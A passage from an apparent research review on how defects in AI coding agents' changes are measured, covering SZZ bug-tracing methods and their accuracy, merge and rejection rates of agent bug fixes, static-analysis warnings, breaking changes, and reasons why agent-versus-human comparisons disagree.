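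Suppose the online shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and an agent writes the line that checks the total.

| Commit | Author | The line after this commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | `if total>50:` |
| 2 | Person | `if total > 50:` |
| 3 (the fix) | Person | `if total >= 50:` |

The agent's comparison is wrong because a customer who spends exactly 50 euros still pays for delivery. A reviewer misses this and approves the change. A week later, a developer tidies the file, adding a space on each side of the `>` sign. Then a customer complains, and another developer corrects the comparison.

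The fix altered one line, and the last commit to change that line only added two spaces. SZZ therefore attributes the bug to the developer who made that formatting change. This counts the agent's pull request as bug-free and wrongly adds its bug to the human baseline.

Later versions of SZZ try to prevent this. AG-SZZ ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting, so it would skip the tidying and reach the agent's commit. But it would fail if the developer had also renamed `total` to `order_total`. RA-SZZ recognises renaming and similar refactoring, but it works only for Java, according to *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the shop's program is in Python.

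### Fixes that leave nothing to trace

In the shop's rating function, the agent checked whether `ratings` was empty when it should have checked `valid`. A developer could repair this by adding a second check and leaving every other line alone:

```python
    valid = [r for r in ratings if r is not None]
    if len(valid) == 0:        # added by the fix
        return None            # added by the fix
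    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The fix deleted nothing, so basic SZZ has no line to look up and names no commit at all.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AGENTSZZ* that 17.47% of the Linux kernel bug fixes in their data delete or modify no lines. In another 7.20%, the cause is in a different file from the fix. Searches that rely on `git blame` therefore can't find the cause of nearly a quarter of these bugs.

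A search could look up the neighbouring lines instead. In the shop, those lines come from whoever wrote the function before the agent worked on it. There is a good case for naming that person, because the page already crashed for products whose ratings had all been withdrawn.

For such cases, Lyu and colleagues have their search tool check whether the bug would exist if the commit had never been made. The bug would exist without the agent's commit, so the commit did not induce it. Even a perfect version of SZZ would not trace the bug to the agent's commit, although the reviewer approved an incomplete fix.

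Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*. They asked Claude Code to find the cause of a bug, and it named an earlier, incomplete fix. They marked the answer wrong because the bug came from a still earlier commit that had removed a necessary setting. For a study of overacceptance, the incomplete fix would have been the more useful answer. SZZ is therefore better suited to counting the new bugs that agents add than the old ones they fail to fix.

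### How accurate are the traces?

To test a version of SZZ, researchers need bugs whose causes they already know. Developers sometimes name the guilty commit when they fix a bug, and those working on the Linux kernel often do so with a "Fixes:" line in the commit message. Researchers hide this information, run the search and compare the answers, usually with two measures:

precision = correct commits named ÷ all commits named

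recall = correct commits named ÷ all bug-inducing commits

The table's results for 1,500 Linux kernel fixes come from Tang and colleagues and from Lyu and colleagues, and its results for 79 fixes in Java projects come from Kondo and colleagues. B-SZZ is the basic version of SZZ.

| Method | What it does differently | Linux: precision / recall | Java: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | – | 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.28 / 0.66 |
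| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments and formatting | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.60 |
| MA-SZZ | Also skips merges and similar changes | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.57 |
| RA-SZZ | Also skips refactoring | – | 0.25 / 0.49 |
| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent candidate | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
| LLM4SZZ | A language model judges the candidates | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| AgentSZZ | An agent searches with five Git tools | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.64 |
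| Claude Code | A general coding agent chooses its own method | – | 0.77 / 0.78 |

For the 79 Java fixes, basic SZZ flagged 186 commits as causes, of which only 52 were right. The filters for formatting, merges and refactoring did not help in these tests because they removed correct answers along with wrong ones. Tang and colleagues found that Linux developers sometimes identify a merge, or a change to comments or configuration, as the cause of a problem. Keeping only the most recent candidate raises precision but misses more of the true causes.

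Language models help by judging whether a candidate commit could have caused the bug. In one Linux fix, developers corrected code that read a list without protecting it from simultaneous changes. Tracing the faulty lines led to two commits. LLM4SZZ gave a language model the code before and after each one. The bug was present before and after the first commit, which had only changed an argument of a logging call. The second commit had created the file with the bug already in it, so LLM4SZZ correctly chose that one.

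An agent can also search outside the lines and files that the fix changed. Developers had fixed one Linux bug in a driver, but AgentSZZ traced it to a rewrite of event handling in a shared library four years earlier. It began with `git blame`, found only a harmless reorganisation, and then searched the repository for the functions involved.

Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code even more freedom. They gave it the repository, the fix and a short request to find the change that caused the bug. In about 80% of runs, it read through the history before opening individual commits, and `git blame` made up only 1.3% of its Git commands. The average search cost about 17 cents.

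Some of the remaining errors are in the developers' labels. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 Java cases in which Claude Code disagreed with the label at least once in three runs. They judged Claude Code wrong in six cases and the label wrong in seven, and found the other nine ambiguous. In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit introduced a hidden fault and a later commit triggered it by using the code in a new way, so either could count as the cause.

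After the team corrected or removed the doubtful cases, Claude Code reached a precision and recall of 0.94 on the remaining 67. This score is probably too high. The team rechecked only the labels that Claude Code disagreed with, so any wrong label it matched still counted as a success. Removing ambiguous cases also made the test easier.

Security researchers have their own versions, because to know which releases of a program are vulnerable, they need to find out when the vulnerability first appeared. V-SZZ follows each deleted line back to the commit that first introduced it, which in the free-delivery example would be the agent's. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) argues that choosing the candidate nearest to the fix, as some other methods do, doesn't suit vulnerabilities. In tests on 284 vulnerabilities in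 C and C++ programs, *CommitShield* (2025) measured a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.79 for V-SZZ, against 0.46 and 0.67 for the basic version. The paper's own tool, which uses a language model, beat V-SZZ by about 22 percentage points in precision and three in recall.

### What SZZBench tests

Scores like these show how often a method fails on real projects but not why, since a single real bug may combine renaming, merges and a fix that only adds lines. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) therefore built 279 small artificial Git histories with known answers. The histories fall into 17 categories, including formatting changes, moved code, reverts and partial fixes. For nearly every history, a tool passes only if it identifies exactly the right commits.

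The evaluation covered four tools in nine configurations, none of which used a language model. PyDriller, a Python library that many researchers use to analyse repositories, passed 161 of the 279 tests. A rule that always picks the second commit in the history passed 160. The two passed only 97 of the same tests, so PyDriller's results aren't just guesses, but a total score is a poor measure of what a tool can do.

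No configuration passed any of the 17 tests for bugs of omission or deletion. In 14 of these tests, the fix only adds code, as with the shop's second check, and no tool returned any commit.

One configuration tracked individual symbols rather than whole lines. This would solve the free-delivery example, since the `>` sign still dates from the agent's commit. Tracking symbols succeeded on 31 tests where basic SZZ failed, but it missed 23 others that basic SZZ got right. It can fail when a fix only inserts a symbol, as in changing `return locked` to `return !locked`, because there is no earlier symbol to trace.

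The pass rates show that these tools consistently miss certain kinds of bugs, a problem researchers can't correct by collecting more data. The rates don't estimate accuracy on real projects because the histories are artificial.

### Agents and people in the same projects

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used PyDriller's SZZ to compare merged pull requests, 2,275 from agents and 2,275 from humans. All came from Python projects with more than 100 stars, and the data ended on 20 November 2025. For each project, the team divided the time between the first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and sampled as many human as agent pull requests from each. The two groups changed similar numbers of lines.

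The researchers found bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix", "crash" and "resolve". They counted a pull request as bug-inducing if the SZZ algorithm traced a fix to at least one of its commits.

The share of pull requests that introduced bugs was lower for agents than for people in all four quarters. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter (p = 0.021), and it would not have remained significant after a strict correction for testing four quarters. Cramér's V, which measures the size of the difference from 0 (no association between authorship and bugs) to 1 (a perfect association), ranged from 0.015 to 0.068, which the team classes as negligible.

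A difference with a negligible V can still matter in practice. If about 20% of the last quarter's pull requests were bug-inducing, a V of 0.068 would mean rates of roughly 17% for agents and 23% for people. For verified follow-up fixes, the agents' odds were 1.6 times as high as people's, which corresponds to a V of only about 0.04. So "negligible" here doesn't rule out a difference of that size in either direction.

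The agents' share also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers or agents may have improved, but developers generally had less time to find and fix bugs from the later pull requests, which would produce the same decline.

The team acknowledge that the tracing is weak. In an earlier test on other projects, PyDriller had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. That test started from confirmed bug fixes, whereas this study found its fixes by keyword. Tracing a commit that didn't fix a bug can only produce a false link. If 44% of the commits this study found were bug fixes, as in König and colleagues' keyword search, about 17% of the traced links would be right (0.39 × 0.44). With the 91% precision that Khosravani and Mockus measured for their keyword search, about 35% would be right.

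### How false links distort a comparison

False links between bugs and earlier changes can hide a real difference between agents and people or create one that doesn't exist. The table shows two invented comparisons, each with 1,000 agent pull requests and 1,000 human ones. In both, SZZ finds 60% of the bug-inducing pull requests, and only 40% of those it flags are bug-inducing.

| | Real gap: agents | Real gap: people | No gap: agents | No gap: people |
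|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bug-inducing | 120 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly traced | 72 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrongly traced | 90 | 90 | 60 | 120 |
| Counted as bug-inducing | 162 | 138 | 120 | 180 |

On the left, agents actually introduce 50% more bugs, and with 1,000 pull requests in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap. The false links add equally to both groups' bug counts, which shrinks the gap to 17%. Chance could explain a gap of that size, so a researcher would probably report no significant difference.

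On the right, the groups are equally reliable, but people receive twice as many false links as agents, so they appear 50% worse. This could happen if people do most of the tidying, since SZZ would often attribute bugs in the lines they reformatted to them. If agents did most of the tidying, they would appear worse instead.

Missed links can distort the result in the same way. If agents leave out necessary checks more often than people do, more of the fixes to their work will only add lines, and SZZ will miss a larger share of their bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had no developer-checked record of which changes caused the bugs in their projects, so they couldn't measure how either kind of error was divided between agents and people.

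### The last commit to the same file

Khosravani and Mockus used a much coarser trace on far more data, with over 60 million bug-fixing commits. For each bug fix by a person, they looked up the previous commit to the same file, whichever lines it had changed, and checked whether an AI tool had made it. They then calculated, for each tool:

ratio = share of human bug fixes that came directly after one of the tool's commits to the same file ÷ the tool's share of all commits in the project

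The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. A ratio of 0.33 means that if Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, only about 10% of the fixes came right after one of them. The share would be 30% if its commits were as likely as any others to be followed by a fix.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer defects, because agents and people may work on different files. If half of Claude Code's commits changed only documentation and all of people's commits changed code, the ratio would be about 0.6 even if both wrote equally reliable code. The ratios also leave out agents' repairs of their own work.

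To validate the shortcut, the researchers compared it with ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of a human bug fix and a file it changed. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an AI tool or a person had made the earlier change. However, almost all of the earlier changes were by people. The shortcut attributed 2.0% of the pairs (about seven) to AI, and the line-by-line method attributed 1.1% (about four). A rule that always answered "person" would therefore also have agreed with the line-by-line method about 99% of the time.

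Khosravani and Mockus argue that the shortcut overstates AI's role, so the true ratios should be even lower, but their argument rests on a difference of about three pairs. The comparison also can't show whether either method found the real cause of a bug, because they used SZZ itself as the standard.

Missing data add to the uncertainty. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits are absent from the collection, so the commit that appears to come just before a fix often doesn't. Khosravani and Mockus want to measure the ratios again on live repositories.

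### Checking each link

Researchers can reduce false links by investigating each one. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced, starts from published security fixes, traces them back with `git blame`, and looks for an AI tool's signature on the commits it finds. Language models then examine each vulnerability to judge whether the commit caused it. Infosecurity Magazine reported 74 confirmed cases in *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, more of them from Claude Code than from any other tool.

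Compared with unchecked SZZ links, these cases are stronger evidence that particular AI-written changes caused harm. They don't show how often AI-written changes introduce vulnerabilities, because the tracker counts the vulnerabilities but not the total number of AI-written changes. They also don't show that Claude Code is less safe than other tools, because it usually signs its commits, so a search for signatures will find more of its mistakes.

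## What is known about machine-written bug fixes in particular?

About a quarter of the agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories are bug fixes. Most field studies pool them with features, documentation and tests. A fix can be faulty, as a new feature can, but it can also leave the original bug in place, and pooling hides this second kind of failure.

### How a fix can fail

The shop's developers wanted the agent to stop the product page from crashing when nobody had rated a product. The agent's fix could have failed in three ways:

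- The original bug remains. Suppose the shop's code contains two copies of `average_rating`, and the agent corrects the one that the product page doesn't use. The agent's new test calls the corrected copy and passes, but the page still crashes.
- The agent repairs only part of the bug. This is what happened in the shop, where the page now works for unrated products but not for products whose ratings have all been withdrawn.
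- The fix creates a new bug. Suppose the page of best-rated products already had a workaround that caught the division error and counted an unrated product as zero. After the agent's change there is no error to catch, so the page receives `None` instead of a number. Python can't sort `None` among numbers, and a page that used to work now crashes.

These failures leave different traces. If the agent's fix leaves all or part of a bug in place, a correct SZZ search won't link that bug to the agent's commit, because the bug is older. The customer's problem report isn't a reliable record either, because GitHub can automatically close a linked report when maintainers merge a pull request meant to fix it, whether or not the fix works. A new bug should be easier to trace. In the example, though, a developer would probably repair the page of best-rated products, and `git blame` would then point to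 whoever wrote the workaround.

Field studies rarely separate the three. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, for example, verified follow-up fixes for both bugs that agents introduced and bugs that agents left unfixed.

### Which fixes get merged

Maintainers reject many of the fixes that agents propose, and rejected fixes can't fail later in the project. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) counted the outcomes of all 8,106 agent fixes from December 2024 to July 2025 in AIDev's popular repositories.

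| Agent | Fixes proposed | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 4,338 | 81.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,993 | 42.4% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| Devin | 1,249 | 42.9% | 54.0% | 3.0% |
| Cursor | 411 | 68.4% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code | 115 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| All | 8,106 | 65.0% | 26.1% | 8.9% |

Maintainers merge agents' fixes somewhat less often than their other work. Based on Kraishan's total of about 24,000 merges in this collection, they merged about 73% of the pull requests that weren't fixes. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub*, found that maintainers merged documentation and updates to build and testing systems most often, in contrast to bug fixes and performance work.

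Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, report a rejection rate of 46.41%, much higher than the 26.1% that Alam and colleagues found in the same pull requests. They left out Codex, because its label doesn't show how much of a fix the agent wrote, and counted only fixes that maintainers had already merged or closed. The other four agents had 1,497 rejections out of 3,225 decisions. Adding Codex lowers the rate to 28.6%, and also including open pull requests in the total lowers it to 26.1%.

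A pull request can be closed for reasons other than a wrong fix. Alam and colleagues read a random sample of 326 closed pull requests to find the main reason each had failed. In 22.1% of cases, another pull request had already solved the problem. For example, a fix for a data-conversion error in Microsoft's Orleans framework became unnecessary when a broader change to the same code was merged. Another 9.2% were closed automatically because nobody had touched them for a while, and 8.0% concerned problems that no longer mattered much.

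The fix itself was at fault in fewer than half the cases. Tests failed in 18.1%, and the fix was incorrect or incomplete in 15.3%. One of these was meant to make a program handle division by zero consistently, but reviewers decided it wasn't a valid fix. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical causes account for 38.7% of the sample. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a similar figure for rejected agent pull requests of all types, 35.7% of which reflected clear failures by the agent.

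Abujadallah and colleagues found fewer incorrect fixes in their sample of 306 rejections. Seventeen were incorrect or incomplete and two more solved only part of the problem, or 6.2% in total. Another 21 failed their automated checks. In 23 cases the agent itself broke down, sometimes before writing any code. The team could find no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. They relied on the discussion and the test results. Alam and colleagues also examined the code changes, which may explain why they identified more wrong fixes. Their readers also agreed with each other more often (a kappa of 0.82, against 0.605).

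Only one of the 306 cases had the stated reason that the fix would break something else. Agents' fixes may seldom do that, the damage may mostly show up as failed tests, or reviewers may not see it. A reviewer can judge whether a fix does what it should by comparing it with the problem report, but could find the crash on the shop's page of best-rated products only by thinking to look at a page that the pull request doesn't mention.

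The number of comments hardly distinguishes accepted fixes from rejected ones. The median was two for merged fixes from the four agents and ranged from one to 4.5 across the different kinds of rejection.

### New warnings after the merge

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined the 1,210 merged agent fixes from AIDev's popular Python repositories. They ran SonarQube, an automatic code checker, on each project just before and just after the merge, and counted any warning that appeared only in the later version as new.

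| Agent | Merged fixes | Fixes with new warnings | New warnings | Most in one fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 456 | 30 |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 235 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 99 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 331 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 69 | 35 |

Of the agents' fixes, 84% added no warnings, although Cynthia and colleagues write that such fixes "frequently" introduce quality problems. The averages also depend on a few pull requests. Cursor averaged 8.3 new warnings per fix, the most of any agent, but a single pull request produced 233 of its 331 new warnings. Without that pull request, the average would be about 2.5.

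When the researchers divided the warnings by the number of changed lines, the differences between agents mostly disappeared. Cursor's median was still higher, but the difference across all five agents was not statistically significant. More than three quarters of Cursor's fixes had no warnings, so a median above zero must come from the fixes that had at least one. The comparison therefore suggests that agents' fixes add warnings at similar rates per line when they add any, but it doesn't show that the agents are equally likely to add them.

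Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 were code smells, most often text that the code repeated instead of storing once. Another 83 marked security-sensitive code that needed review, such as code that encrypts data. The remaining 48 warned of bugs, and SonarQube gave 41 of these its highest severity.

Nearly half of the bug warnings (23) were about calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function. Python stops with an error when it runs such a call, so either these were false alarms or the projects' tests never ran those lines before the merge. Cynthia and colleagues treat the warnings as signs of risk and didn't check whether each one was a real fault.

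The warnings also don't show whether the agent fixed the original bug. SonarQube examines the code, not the customer's report, so a fix that leaves the bug in place may get no warning, and a correct fix that repeats an error message may get one. Someone would have to reproduce each bug in the old version and then repeat the same steps in the new version to check whether it was gone. The study also has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people's fixes add fewer warnings.

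### Changes that could break other code

A breaking change alters code that other parts of the program rely on. If the shop's agent renamed `average_rating` to `mean_rating`, any file that still used the old name would crash. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched for such changes in AIDev's Python pull requests. Its tool reconstructed the code before and after each edit and looked for 17 patterns, such as removed functions and altered parameters.

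In bug fixes, 2.69% of the agents' file changes contained a potential breaking change, compared with 5.32% of people's. Agents also had a lower rate than people when adding features. Their rate was higher in refactoring (6.72% against 4.36%) and in routine chores (9.35% against 4.95%), so a rate pooled across all types of work would be misleading about bug fixes.

The agents' advantage in fixes may be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a file again for every commit that changed it. If a developer adds a function in one commit and renames it in the next, that counts as a potential breaking change, although no other code ever used the old name. People usually make more commits per pull request than agents do, so this probably happens more often in their pull requests. Across all types of work in the study, human pull requests averaged 36 file changes and agent ones five, so a few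 large human pull requests could strongly affect the result. The researchers also didn't limit the comparison to merged pull requests.

Two of the researchers each checked a sample of 94 detections; one confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the program was seldom wrong when it reported one of the patterns it looked for. They didn't measure how many breaking changes it missed. The program can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves the function's name and parameters alone, such as the shop's function returning `None` where it used to raise an error. It also counts changes that broke nothing because no other code used the function. The lower rate shows that agents' fixes less often alter the outward form of the code, which is only one way a fix can create a new bug.

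### How often people get fixes wrong

People's fixes fail too. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a 2011 paper by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other.

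That is several times the 4.5% of merged agent pull requests for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified a follow-up fix, but the comparison doesn't show that agents are better at fixing bugs. The 4.5% covers changes of every type, most of which weren't fixes, and counts only repairs made within 30 days. Operating systems are also unusually difficult to repair, and Yin and colleagues looked only at bugs that had gone unnoticed until release. Given the human figures, a finding that 15% of agents' merged fixes were wrong wouldn't by itself show that agents do worse than people.

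Yin and colleagues also found that the developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well enough. In 27% of cases, the developer had never touched the files being fixed. This could matter more with agents, because a developer can now ask for a fix in code they have never read and then review it themselves.

Incomplete fixes were also common before agents. In two parts of the Eclipse programming environment and in Mozilla, between 22% and 33% of bugs were mentioned in more than one commit. Developers sometimes split a repair on purpose, so not all of these first attempts had failed. A frequent cause of the actual failures was a mistake in a condition, like the shop agent's check of the wrong list.

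*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains of regressions, which are bugs that stop something from working after a change. In these chains, the commit that repairs one regression accidentally causes another. The follow-up fix is therefore itself a wrongly accepted fix, and a study that stops at the first repair will miss it.

### Repair systems in regular use

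Some organisations have run automatic repair systems on real software for years and should be able to say how accepted fixes turned out, but most of what they have published is about whether fixes were accepted.

Repairnator was an early bot that monitored open-source Java projects for failed builds and tried to repair them. It submitted its patches under an invented human name, so maintainers judged them without knowing a machine had written them. *Repairnator Patches Programs Automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reported five patches that maintainers merged. These show that such a system can produce acceptable fixes, but five is far too few to estimate how often accepted fixes are wrong.

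Facebook used its system SapFix on much larger programs. In *SapFix* (2019), Marginean, Bader and colleagues describe repairs to six production systems, each with tens of millions of lines of code. SapFix tested its own patches and then sent them to engineers, who made the final decision.

Meta (formerly Facebook) later built an agent that repairs code when tests fail. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the agent's fixes and accepted 31.5% of those, or about a quarter of all the fixes it generated. The engineers were selective, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the fixes they accepted were wrong.

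The same gap exists in security patching. Google DeepMind announced its agent CodeMender in October 2025 and said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it to the projects' maintainers. The count of accepted patches does not show whether any of them left part of a vulnerability open.

Companies that record crashes could check some of this with little effort. They could count how often the same crash came back after each accepted machine-written fix, and compare that with crashes that people had fixed. This would reveal fixes that left the original bug in place, and some that only partly repaired it.

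## Why do studies disagree on whether machine-written changes are worse?

Researchers have compared agents' changes with people's in many ways, and the results conflict. The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | What the study counted | Unit | Period | Compared with | Agents' rate next to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reverts within 90 days | Pull request | Dec 2024 – July 2025 | Human pull requests, partly from other projects | Codex lower, Devin higher |
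| Gupta | Reverts | Pull request | March – May 2026 | Unmarked pull requests | Codex and Claude lower |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverts | Commit | To autumn 2025 | Human commits, same projects | Claude Code and Aider lower, OpenHands higher |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Human bug fixes right after a tool's commit to the same file | Commit | To autumn 2025 | The tool's share of all commits | Lower for all three tools |
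| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Bugs traced with SZZ | Pull request | To Nov 2025 | Human pull requests, same projects | Similar or lower |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | Pull request | Dec 2024 – June 2025 | Human pull requests, same projects | Higher |
| *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* | Bug fixes and all later changes | Line | May 2025 – May 2026 | Human lines, same projects | Higher for bug fixes, no clear difference overall |
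| Popescu and colleagues | Early rewriting | Commit | From June 2025, three weeks each | Human commits | Slightly higher |
| Rahman and Shihab | All later changes | Line | Dec 2024 – Dec 2025 | Human lines, same projects | Lower if each pull request counts equally |

Some of these results are compatible. Developers can revert a faulty change or fix it, and if they usually fix agents' mistakes, agents' changes will have fewer reverts and more follow-up fixes, as Codex's did in 2025. Similarly, Xia and Miller found that agents' lines needed more bug fixes but did not change more often overall.

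The studies still conflict on two points. Researchers who tracked code after it was merged found more bug fixes following agents' work than people's, while those who traced bugs back to the code that introduced them found as many or fewer bugs from agents. Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code was changed sooner than people's, but Rahman and Shihab found that it was changed later.

### The same code, analysed 88 ways

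Rahman and colleagues tested how much disagreement the choice of method alone can produce. They took one set of 2,802 merged pull requests from AIDev and varied how they tracked each line, which files they left out, whether they gave equal weight to each line or to each pull request, and whether they compared code across all projects or only within each one. This gave them 88 analyses, half for Devin and half for the other four agents combined.

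For the other four agents, the method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. Their code lasted longer than people's or about as long. For Devin, the result depended on the method. The team ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with people's across all projects. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner. Only three did when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, which is no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Within projects, they found no reliable difference for Devin in any analysis.

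A single bundled file greatly raised the raw percentage of lines from human pull requests that had changed by the end of 2025. About 205,000 of the added lines were generated or copied from outside code, and 96% of these were in human pull requests, mostly in that file. The human percentage was 50.3% with these lines included and 30.1% without them. The agents' percentage was about 23% either way.

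The team also re-ran five published designs on this code, and each result changed when they altered a single design choice. Two careful studies of the same code can therefore disagree. But all 88 analyses used the same pull requests, so they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from studying different agents, tasks and projects.

### Different agents, different work

Studies of pull requests and studies of commits mostly observe different tools, because Codex leaves identifiable traces almost only in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in commits. The two kinds of search also rarely find the same projects. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, and Khosravani and Mockus's search of commits found Codex in 37 of those repositories.

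Differences in the tools studied may account for much of the first conflict. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison with people mostly covers Devin and Codex, while Khosravani and Mockus calculated their tracing ratios for Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider. The two studies share almost no agent code, so both could be right about the tools they cover.

Agents and people also do different types of work. In AIDev, 43.0% of agent pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of human ones. If new features need more repairs than other work, this difference makes agents look worse in studies of pull requests. But the agents that Khosravani and Mockus found through commits did more fixing than people in the same projects.

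They argue that this split comes from how developers use an agent, because Devin's work differs in the same way. Features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. Part of this difference may come from counting commits instead of pull requests. If Devin opens a pull request for a feature and then corrects its own code twice before the merge, that counts as one feature by pull request, but one feature and two fixes by commit. The pull requests also date from before August 2025 and the commits from December 2025 onwards, so Devin's tasks may have changed in between.

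Mazloomzadeh and colleagues may have found no excess of bugs because their method of tracing bugs to the changes that caused them is error-prone, and false links can hide a real excess. Differences between tools don't explain the result, because the team identified agent pull requests by the same marks as AIDev.

### Machine-written code in the human baseline

Suppose 6% of machine-written changes are defective and 3% of people's, so the true ratio is 2. If 10% of the changes recorded as human are really machine-written, the human group's rate becomes

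0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 6% = 3.3%,

and the researcher sees a ratio of 6 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.8. More generally, if *R* is the true ratio and *c* the share of the human group that is machine-written,

observed ratio = *R* ÷ (1 + *c*(*R* − 1)).

If unmarked AI code is as good as marked AI code, counting it as human code can shrink the measured gap in defect rates but not reverse it. If the unmarked code is worse, the gap can reverse. For example, people's code might have a defect rate of 3%, marked agents' code 4% and unmarked AI code 9%. If a fifth of the human group is unmarked AI code, that group's rate is 4.2%, so the marked agents look slightly better than people although they are worse.

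Rahman and colleagues examined 200 of AIDev's human pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%). AI use that left no trace would add to this. If 5.5% of the human pull requests were machine-written, a true ratio of 1.68 for follow-up fixes would appear as 1.62, so contamination on this scale would hardly change that result.

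Ordinary bots may matter more. In the same check, about 21% of the pull requests counted as human came from automation, mostly programs that update dependencies. These bots hardly affect a comparison of lines, since they added only 676 of the roughly 379,000 lines counted as human. They have more effect on a comparison of pull requests, where a routine version update counts as much as any other change and rarely needs a bug fix. If Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' human group had the same share of bots, and none of the bots' pull requests needed a fix, people's own rate would be 2.96% instead of 2.34%, and the agents' rate would be 1.24 times the human rate instead of 1.57 times.

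The agent group also contains human work. Rahman and Shihab checked 325 merged agent pull requests and found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in only 67%. The agent and a person had each made some of them in 22%, a person had made them all in 6%, and the rest were unclear. Leaving out the pull requests they knew to be human work barely changed their survival results.

### Who makes the repair

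Khosravani and Mockus's tracing ratio counts only the bug fixes that people make, so it falls when agents repair their own faults.

In a hypothetical project, Claude Code makes 300 commits and people make 700, and 10% of each group's commits are faulty. Agents repair 60% of Claude Code's faulty commits and 10% of people's.

| | Claude Code's commits | People's commits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 | 700 |
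| Faulty | 30 | 70 |
| Repaired by agents | 18 | 7 |
| Repaired by people | 12 | 63 |

People make 75 fixes, and 12 of them (16%) follow a Claude Code commit. Claude Code made 30% of all commits, so the ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.30, or 0.53, even though both groups are equally reliable. If Claude Code's commits were faulty twice as often, people would fix 24 of its faults, and the ratio would still be only 0.92.

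The actual ratio for Claude Code was 0.33. In the example, if quality were equal, agents would have to repair about 77% of Claude Code's faults to bring the ratio that low. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines, which would give a ratio of 0.64. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' figure of 70% for fixes by the same agent would give 0.42. Self-repair could therefore explain much of the low ratio, but probably not all of it.

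### Size, tasks and projects

Larger changes have more places for faults, so counting faults per pull request makes agents that write large changes look worse. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, agents and people changed similar numbers of lines overall, but Claude Code's and Devin's pull requests were larger than people's, while Copilot's and Codex's were smaller. Size may explain many of the differences between agents, since most differences in new code warnings disappeared when Cynthia and colleagues divided the warnings by the number of changed lines. But size probably doesn't explain Codex's high rate of follow-up fixes, at least if its pull requests were also small in other languages.

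Difficult tasks probably also lead to more repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. Many commits often mean the task was hard. If developers keep the hardest tasks for themselves, agents will look better than they would if both did equally hard tasks.

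Broad task types seem to matter less. When Rahman and Shihab compared lines written by agents and people within the same project, the hazard ratio was 0.83. Comparing only lines from the same type of task as well, such as features or fixes, changed it only to 0.87. However, a task type can include very different work. Correcting a spelling mistake and repairing a payment system may both count as fixes.

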